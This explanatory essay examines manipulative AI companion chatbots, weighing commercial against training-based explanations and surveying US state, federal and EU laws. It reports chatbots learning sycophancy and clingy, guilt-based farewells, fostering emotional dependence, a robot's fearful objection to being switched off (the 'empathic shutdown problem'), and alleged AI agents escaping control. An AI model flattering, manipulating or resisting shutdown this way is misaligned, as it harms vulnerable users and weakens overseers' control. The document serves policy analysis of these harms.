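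People still disagree about what would happen if one of the causes went away. Without a profit motive, chatbots could still learn to flatter. If a charity with no revenue to protect trained a chatbot on thumbs-up clicks, people would still click for flattery, and the chatbot would probably learn to provide it. Solving alignment would not prevent deliberate manipulation, because a company that had perfect control over its model and wanted long sessions could instruct the model to be clingy, much as xAI instructed a companion to be jealous.

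### Eight possible causes of a jealous companion

Knox and colleagues offer a way to hold both accounts at once. They take a harmful trait of AI companions, trace it back to possible causes and forward to possible harms. The causes come from a common list of eight:

- the digital nature of companions, which lets them run forever and at any hour
- training data that expresses the trait
- misaligned objectives, such as a reward for engagement
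- commercial incentives
- short product cycles, which leave little time to test long relationships
- the lack of settled norms for relationships with AI
- design for believability, so that the companion seems to have feelings
- design that serves what users want now over what they want for themselves, like handing a cigarette to someone who hopes to quit

One of the traits is "high attachment anxiety", meaning neediness, jealousy and hostility to the user's other relationships. It can have different origins in different products. In 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot told the journalist Kevin Roose that he was not happily married and was really in love with it. Microsoft had no obvious reason to want this from a search assistant, so imitation of human writing seems the most likely cause. Character.AI, however, has hosted a character called "possessive boyfriend", which users picked because they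 wanted one.

The list mixes causes that ethics researchers emphasise with causes that safety researchers emphasise, and different traits have different causes from it. Knox and colleagues trace another trait, the lack of any natural end to the relationship, mainly to the companion's digital nature. They also cite commercial incentives and some other causes, but not training data or misaligned objectives, so better training would do little about it. They name all eight causes as possible contributors to attachment anxiety, which is probably realistic but doesn't help anyone decide which to fix first.

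They describe all these links as hypotheses for later experiments. They also give little attention to links between causes, and one such link connects the two accounts. A company that earns more from longer use has a reason to choose engagement as the reward, and that reward may then produce jealousy that nobody asked for. The ethics account covers the company's reason for choosing the reward, and the safety account covers what the reward may produce.

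Design decisions can also make a companion harder to control. If a company makes a companion appear afraid, to make it more believable, people may be unwilling to switch it off even when they think it dangerous. Knox and colleagues call this the "empathic shutdown problem". In an experiment they cite, people were more likely to leave a small robot running if it fearfully objected to being turned off, though the objection didn't require any real wish to survive.

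### Five facts that might separate the readings

The ethics reading is that a company chose the manipulation, or chose engagement and accepted the manipulation that came with it. The safety reading is that training produced manipulative tactics that nobody chose. Both can be true of the same app, so a fact helps decide between them only if it would be surprising under one reading but not the other.

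The farewell audit found no manipulative goodbyes in Flourish, a wellness app. This favours the ethics reading, because it shows that a company can avoid them. A public benefit corporation runs Flourish, and Knox and colleagues suggest that a company's legal form could strongly affect how responsibly it designs a companion. But a company that doesn't depend on long sessions also has less reason to reward them in training. Flourish could lack manipulative goodbyes because its owners wanted a decent product or because its model was never trained with a reward that encourages them, and a single app can't show which explanation is right.

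Chai's developers openly chose engagement as their goal and reported no check on how longer conversations affected users. That comes close to manipulation by Marcia Baron's standard of recklessly pursuing an aim. The developers did not say which kinds of reply their reward favoured, so it is unclear whether anyone chose the tactics. The Chai case therefore supports the ethics reading about the goal but does not show which reading is right about the tactics.

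OpenAI's sycophantic update of April 2025 fits the safety reading better, because a company that wanted that much flattery probably would not have withdrawn the update within days. But embarrassment might also explain the withdrawal, and "unintended" is OpenAI's own description. The release is harder to excuse, because an ethics researcher can accept OpenAI's whole account of the training and still hold the company responsible for launching the update based on user approval, which flattery increases.

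The harm people attribute to ChatGPT continued after the rollback, so one bad release cannot fully explain it. Yudkowsky and Soares treat this as a sign that developers could not remove the behaviour. A critic of OpenAI can answer that the company kept the memory and the human-like manner on purpose, and brought GPT-4o back in August 2025 after publicly admitting the danger of flattery. The continued harm alone is equally consistent with inability and unwillingness. Records of what OpenAI tried, and what it rejected because users would like it less, could show which explanation is right.

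The strongest evidence against deliberate design is that, in the farewell experiments, the cruder tactics lengthened chats but made people much more inclined to quit the app. A competent company that wanted revenue would not choose a tactic that drives customers away, but a chatbot could easily pick one up by imitating fiction or through training that rewarded short-term engagement. A careless company that tracked only message counts could also have chosen such a tactic, so the finding is stronger evidence against shrewd exploitation than against exploitation in general.

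A repeat of the 2025 audit could test whether companies are choosing these tactics. If they are, the tactics that repel customers should disappear from their apps now that the original results are public, while fear-of-missing-out messages, which keep people chatting without annoying them, should remain or spread. But a reward based on months of use could also produce this pattern by teaching a model the same preference without any manager deciding on it.

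### How the choice of reading changes the remedy

If human-like design is the root of the problem, the remedy is to make chatbots less human. The title of a *Wired* interview with Turkle, *Maybe Chatbots Shouldn't Get to Say 'I' or 'Me'*, listed by MIT News, suggests one such change. Removing the first person would prevent some false claims, such as "I missed you", but it might not prevent attachment, since people grew fond even of ELIZA. A system trained for engagement could also still offer one more photo without using the first person.

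Turkle and Pataranutaporn go further, arguing that age limits and other guardrails are worth discussing but distract from the fact that a chatbot is no substitute for human connection. On that view, even a companion with good guardrails is a bad product. Evidence that companions can temporarily relieve loneliness, at least in adults, counts against such a general conclusion.

Those who blame the business model want to change what companies gain from keeping people in the chat. Knox and colleagues suggest restricting some practices that maximise engagement, or requiring companies to give users' well-being priority alongside it. They also propose companions that let a relationship end well. Some Tamagotchis found a partner and left once their owner had raised them successfully. If a companion did the same, its maker would lose a subscriber, so companies that depend on subscriptions are unlikely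 to build one unprompted. These measures would not help a well-meaning developer whose model learns flattery from ratings.

Denton, Davani and colleagues (2026), all at Google, argue in *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* that current training methods reward what pleases people in the moment and miss what happens to them over months. They want developers to train and test models on signals that cover whole conversations and long periods of use. This would address the weakness in single-conversation ratings that the warmth trial exposed.

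But a longer view helps only if the company measures the right thing. Denton and colleagues point to recommender systems, whose makers moved from counting clicks to pursuing "long-term value" and then mostly measured it by whether people kept coming back. By that measure, someone who talks to a companion every night for a year and has stopped seeing her friends would count as a success. A company could adopt the safety remedy in full, aim it at retention, and end up with a chatbot that manipulates users over a longer period.

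Measuring well-being instead is slow and contentious. Denton and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to trace a change in someone's life to a particular chatbot habit, and that such findings usually come too late to shape the model. People also disagree about what is good for them. A developer who trains a companion to send its user out to meet friends overrides what the user asked for that evening, and some users will see that as manipulation too. Denton and colleagues want developers to state whose welfare they are optimising, over what period and by whose values. They describe training as only one of many points of intervention, which leaves room for the ethics tradition's question of who gets to decide what to optimise for.

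## Laws on companion chatbots and the coalitions behind them

American states have passed laws on companion chatbots even though researchers still disagree about who is doing the manipulating. *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) reports that twelve states had done so by September 2026. The laws in New York, California and Hawaii were already in force, and the other nine take effect in 2027. The earliest laws mostly require companies to tell users that they are talking to a machine and to refer people in crisis to a hotline. Several newer ones restrict how a chatbot may behave towards a child.

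### Disclosure and crisis referral

New York's first law took effect on 5 November 2025, according to Orrick's *2026 State Chatbot Laws* (2026). The law's text, given in AGORA's *New York Senate Bill S3008C* (2025), requires companies to tell users that they are not communicating with a human at the start of a conversation (once a day is enough) and at least every three hours in a long one. Companies must also make reasonable efforts to detect suicidal thoughts and refer the user to a crisis service. The state's Attorney General can seek up to $15,000 a day for violations. The law exempts systems designed and marketed mainly for research, efficiency or technical help, so it may not cover a general assistant such as ChatGPT.

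California followed with California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), known as SB 243, which took effect in January 2026. Its definition depends on what a chatbot can do, not on how a company markets it, so it probably covers some general assistants. Each of its main provisions targets a different harm:

- **Disclosure.** The company must say that the chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person would otherwise be misled, and must always say so to users it knows are minors.
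- **Breaks.** Known minors get a reminder to take a break at least every three hours.
- **Sexual content.** The company must take reasonable measures to keep the chatbot from showing minors sexual images or telling them to engage in sexual conduct.
- **Crisis protocol.** The company must have a procedure to prevent the chatbot from producing suicidal content and to refer users at risk to a hotline.
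- **Reporting.** From July 2027 the company must report each year how many crisis referrals it made.
- **Right to sue.** Anyone injured by a violation can claim their actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

The disclosure rules address the risk that users will mistake a chatbot for a person. Michal Luria of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Karpas that very few users make this mistake, and that knowing they are talking to a chatbot does not change how their brains respond. Disclosure is more useful against characters that insist they are human, as Megan Garcia alleged Character.AI's did.

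With reminders every three hours, most conversations will also end before the first one appears. Adam Raine's parents allege that he was using ChatGPT for nearly four hours a day by March 2025, but he might never have seen a reminder if he spread that time over several sessions.

Crisis referrals address a real danger, but counting them shows little about the rest of the conversation. OpenAI says ChatGPT gave Adam such referrals. In an annual report, they would look like evidence that the safeguard worked, even if the chatbot had also urged him to hide his plans, as his parents allege.

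A California Legislature analysis of SB 243 describes chatbots that send "I miss you" to inactive users, a message that plays on guilt. An earlier version of the bill would have restricted unpredictable rewards for users, like those of a slot machine, that encourage heavy use, according to the summary in BillTrack50's *CA SB243* (2025). The final law contains neither that restriction nor any rule on appeals to guilt.

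Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 243 in October 2025 but vetoed a stricter bill, AB 1064. According to the California Legislature's *Governor's Veto AB 1064* (2025), the bill would have kept children from using companion chatbots that were foreseeably capable of specified harmful behaviours, such as encouraging self-harm. Newsom feared that it could amount to a ban on chatbots for minors.

### The stricter laws of 2026

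Washington and Oregon passed laws in March 2026 that extend to engagement and design (Gluck, 2026, *Comparison of Chatbot Laws*). Washington restricts "manipulative engagement techniques" aimed at minors, and IAPP's *A View from DC* gives two examples: building a romantic bond, and asking for gifts or purchases to keep the relationship going. The second resembles the case of the BIMOBIMO user who had to pay to make up with her companion, though the law would not have helped her because she was an adult. Oregon bars companies from letting chatbots simulate romantic interest or emotional dependence with minors, according to MultiState's *Pacific Northwest States Pass Companion Chatbot Legislation*.

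California then replaced SB 243's rules for minors with Adam's Law, named after Adam Raine. Newsom signed it on 10 September 2026, and most of its duties take effect in July 2027. According to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), a company must either determine each user's age or give everyone the protections meant for children. If it admits children, it must assess the risks before releasing a chatbot and take reasonable measures against 14 kinds of behaviour.

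New York's second law, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed on 28 October, takes effect on 1 January 2027. New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026) lists twelve "unsafe" features that companies may not offer to minors. It covers almost any chatbot that holds a continuing conversation but exempts narrow tools such as customer service bots.

| Subject | Adam's Law (California) | New York's second law |
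|---|---|---|
| Memory | Off by default, except for safety and some other purposes | No use of health or personal details from an earlier session or from more than 12 hours ago |
| Flattery | No excessive praise out of proportion to the context | No flattery or sycophancy |
| Emotional pressure | No discouraging breaks, suggesting that the child needs to return often or encouraging emotional reliance | No emotional appeals and no encouragement to self-isolate |
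| Time | One hour per session and two hours a day, unless a parent changes the limits | No limit |
| Civil penalties | Up to $5,000 per child for a negligent violation and $15,000 for an intentional one | Up to $25,000 per violation |

These rules fit the evidence better than disclosure does. OpenAI has acknowledged that its safeguards can weaken in long conversations, and a one-hour limit makes such conversations less likely. Turning off memory removes a feature that the Raines blame for their son's dependence. Still, no trial has tested these limits on children, and the two-hour figure looks like a compromise rather than a measured threshold.

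New York's rule on memory could backfire. If a girl tells a chatbot on Monday that she wants to die, the rule appears to forbid the chatbot from using that fact on Tuesday. Unlike California's law, it has no express exception for safety. New York also bans unprompted questions about a child's feelings, which might include asking whether she is all right. In *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (Levy, 2026), Gluck said that broad or undefined terms leave it unclear "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins".

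The two states also treat accidental violations differently. California requires reasonable measures, so a company with good safeguards might escape liability for one stray sentence. New York bans features that generate the forbidden outputs, with no exception for companies that took reasonable measures. Neither law requires proof that anyone intended the manipulation, though in California intent triples the maximum penalty. The dispute over whether companies design manipulative behaviour or models learn it would therefore matter more to the size of a fine than to liability.

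### Pressure at goodbye

Oregon's law most directly addresses the behaviour in the farewell audit. It bans emotionally manipulative messages when minors try to disconnect, according to Intelligibberish's *AI Regulation Tracker*. Adam's Law would probably cover "You're leaving already?" because it discourages a break, and New York's ban on emotional appeals would cover "I exist solely for you, remember?"

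The wording fits fear-of-missing-out messages least well, although they kept people chatting longest in the farewell experiments. A chatbot that offers a child a selfie as she leaves is not obviously making an emotional appeal or discouraging a break, so a company could drop the guilt trips, keep the selfies and argue that it had complied. Regulators could close this gap by requiring a chatbot to accept a goodbye without introducing anything new. That rule would also be easier to test than a ban on manipulation.

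All three states protect only minors from this pressure. These provisions would not help the adults who spent longer talking to the researchers' chatbot or the young adults whom Chen and Hiniker interviewed.

### The reward used in training

New York bans outputs that "optimize user engagement" in a way that overrides a chatbot's safety guardrails. The ban comes close to addressing the safety researchers' concern, but it covers the chatbot's outputs, not its training. A company could still reward session length in training as long as the resulting messages stayed within its own guardrails. According to Intelligibberish, Oregon's law bans addictive engagement algorithms for minors. A court might apply that ban to a reward like Chai's.

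Adam's Law may restrict the reward indirectly, because it lets a company use personal information from a child's chats only for certain purposes, such as safety or providing a service the child requested. A company would struggle to justify training a model on those chats to hold children's attention, although it might argue that it was maintaining the service. The rule would not stop a company from training a model on adults' chats and giving that model to children.

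The audits under Adam's Law could reveal more, because auditors must receive all the documents reasonably necessary for their work. But the first audits are not due until 2029, and companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue are exempt until 2032. Replika and Character.AI both appear to fall well below that threshold, based on their reported finances. Auditors will therefore probably examine OpenAI and Google years before they examine most specialist companion apps.

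Neither California's nor New York's law requires a company to disclose which signals it rewards in training. Such a rule would impose little burden and would help settle whether chatbots' clinginess comes from fiction, instructions or training.

### Congress and the Federal Trade Commission

Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the GUARD Act in October 2025. It would ban companion chatbots for minors, require age checks, and make it a crime to knowingly offer minors chatbots that solicit sexual conduct or encourage suicide. The bill had not become law by late October 2026, when Levy reported that Congress was doing little to regulate AI.

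The House passed a package on children's online safety in June, but its differences from the Senate's versions left the outcome unclear (PYMNTS, *House Passes Bipartisan Children’s Online Safety Package, but Senate Divide Clouds Prospects*, 2026). In August a Senate committee advanced four proposals of its own on addictive design and chatbots. Several senators had called the House package "toothless" (Law360, *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel*). A separate Senate bill, the SAFE KIDS Act, is partly intended to prevent unhealthy emotional dependence (Ripon Advance, *Bipartisan bill to protect children from AI chatbot harm sponsored by Curtis*, 2026).

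In September 2025, the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces US consumer protection law, ordered Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to explain how they make money from engagement, develop characters and test for harm to children. The answers could include internal records that outside researchers lack. But the Commission issued the orders under its power to study industries, which normally leads to a report rather than a penalty. A similar study of social media companies ran from December 2020 to September 2024, so a full report by the end of 2026 would be unusually quick.

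### The European Union's ban on manipulation

The EU's AI Act has banned certain manipulative AI systems since February 2025. The ban protects adults as well as children. It covers purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques that seriously impair a person's ability to make an informed decision, lead them to make one they would not otherwise have made, and cause or are likely to cause significant harm. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

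A technique can qualify because of its objective or its effect, and according to the Act's preamble, the company need not have intended the harm. The Act could therefore cover manipulation that a model learned in training, though lawyers could still argue over what "purposefully" means when nobody chose the technique. Significant harm may be the harder condition to meet. An extra minute of chat would not qualify, but harm can build up over time, so months of lost sleep or isolation might.

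The Act also bans exploiting people's vulnerability, but only if it comes from age, disability or a particular social or economic situation. Williams and colleagues' chatbot learned to target simulated users who were gullible or dependent on it. The Act's list does not include gullibility, dependence on a chatbot or loneliness.

### Complaints that joined the two traditions

In January 2025 three advocacy groups asked the Federal Trade Commission to investigate Replika's maker, Luka, which Italy's privacy regulator was already pursuing. They alleged that Luka advertised deceptively and designed its companions to make users emotionally dependent. The groups were Tech Justice Law Project, which brings cases over harm from technology; Young People's Alliance, which campaigns on issues that affect young Americans; and Encode, a youth-led organisation that had co-sponsored a 2024 California bill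 on catastrophic risks from advanced AI. They could make this complaint without agreeing about superintelligence. The complaint does not oblige the Commission to act, and Luka was not among the seven companies the Commission sent orders to that September.

The Garcia case brought similar groups together. The Center for Humane Technology, which had become known for criticising addictive social media, advised Garcia's lawyers on the technology. In 2023 its founders had also begun to warn about the race to build more powerful AI.

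*Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law*, from November 2026, goes much further. In it, Irreplaceable Education Fund, the consumer advocates Public Citizen, the child-safety group Heat Initiative and The Alliance for Secure AI sue Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX under a California law against unfair business practices. They want a court order, not damages. The complaint opens with AI agents that allegedly escaped OpenAI's control and hacked another company's platform, then moves on to bioweapons and human extinction. It does not start from companion chatbots, so it shows that the alliance has grown but adds no evidence about manipulation.

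Child-safety and consumer groups get technical help from their alliance with AI safety groups, including research that can show what a company should have foreseen. In return, AI safety groups get cases with identifiable victims, which persuade legislators and juries more easily than forecasts of harm do. Laws on companion chatbots also establish duties that AI safety groups want for all powerful AI, such as risk assessments before release and independent audits.

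Some companies have supported legislation too. *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (Lecher, 2026) reports that OpenAI supported Adam's Law while Adam's parents were suing the company. Companies have also tried to write rules that exempt some of their key products, according to *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws* (McQue, 2026). Opponents include the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank. Its article *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (Ambrose, 2026) argues that differing state laws would complicate compliance without protecting children much, and favors parental controls and targeted safeguards instead.

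The allies want to stop different things. Many safety groups most fear the development of more capable models, which a law against chatbots flattering children would not slow. A pause on frontier models would not help someone attached to a companion that runs on a small, freely available model. The November complaint also accepts AI companies' warnings of catastrophe, saying that they "are not wrong". Critics such as Kayser-Bril, who regard such warnings as a distraction, could support Adam's Law and still find much of the complaint's reasoning misguided.
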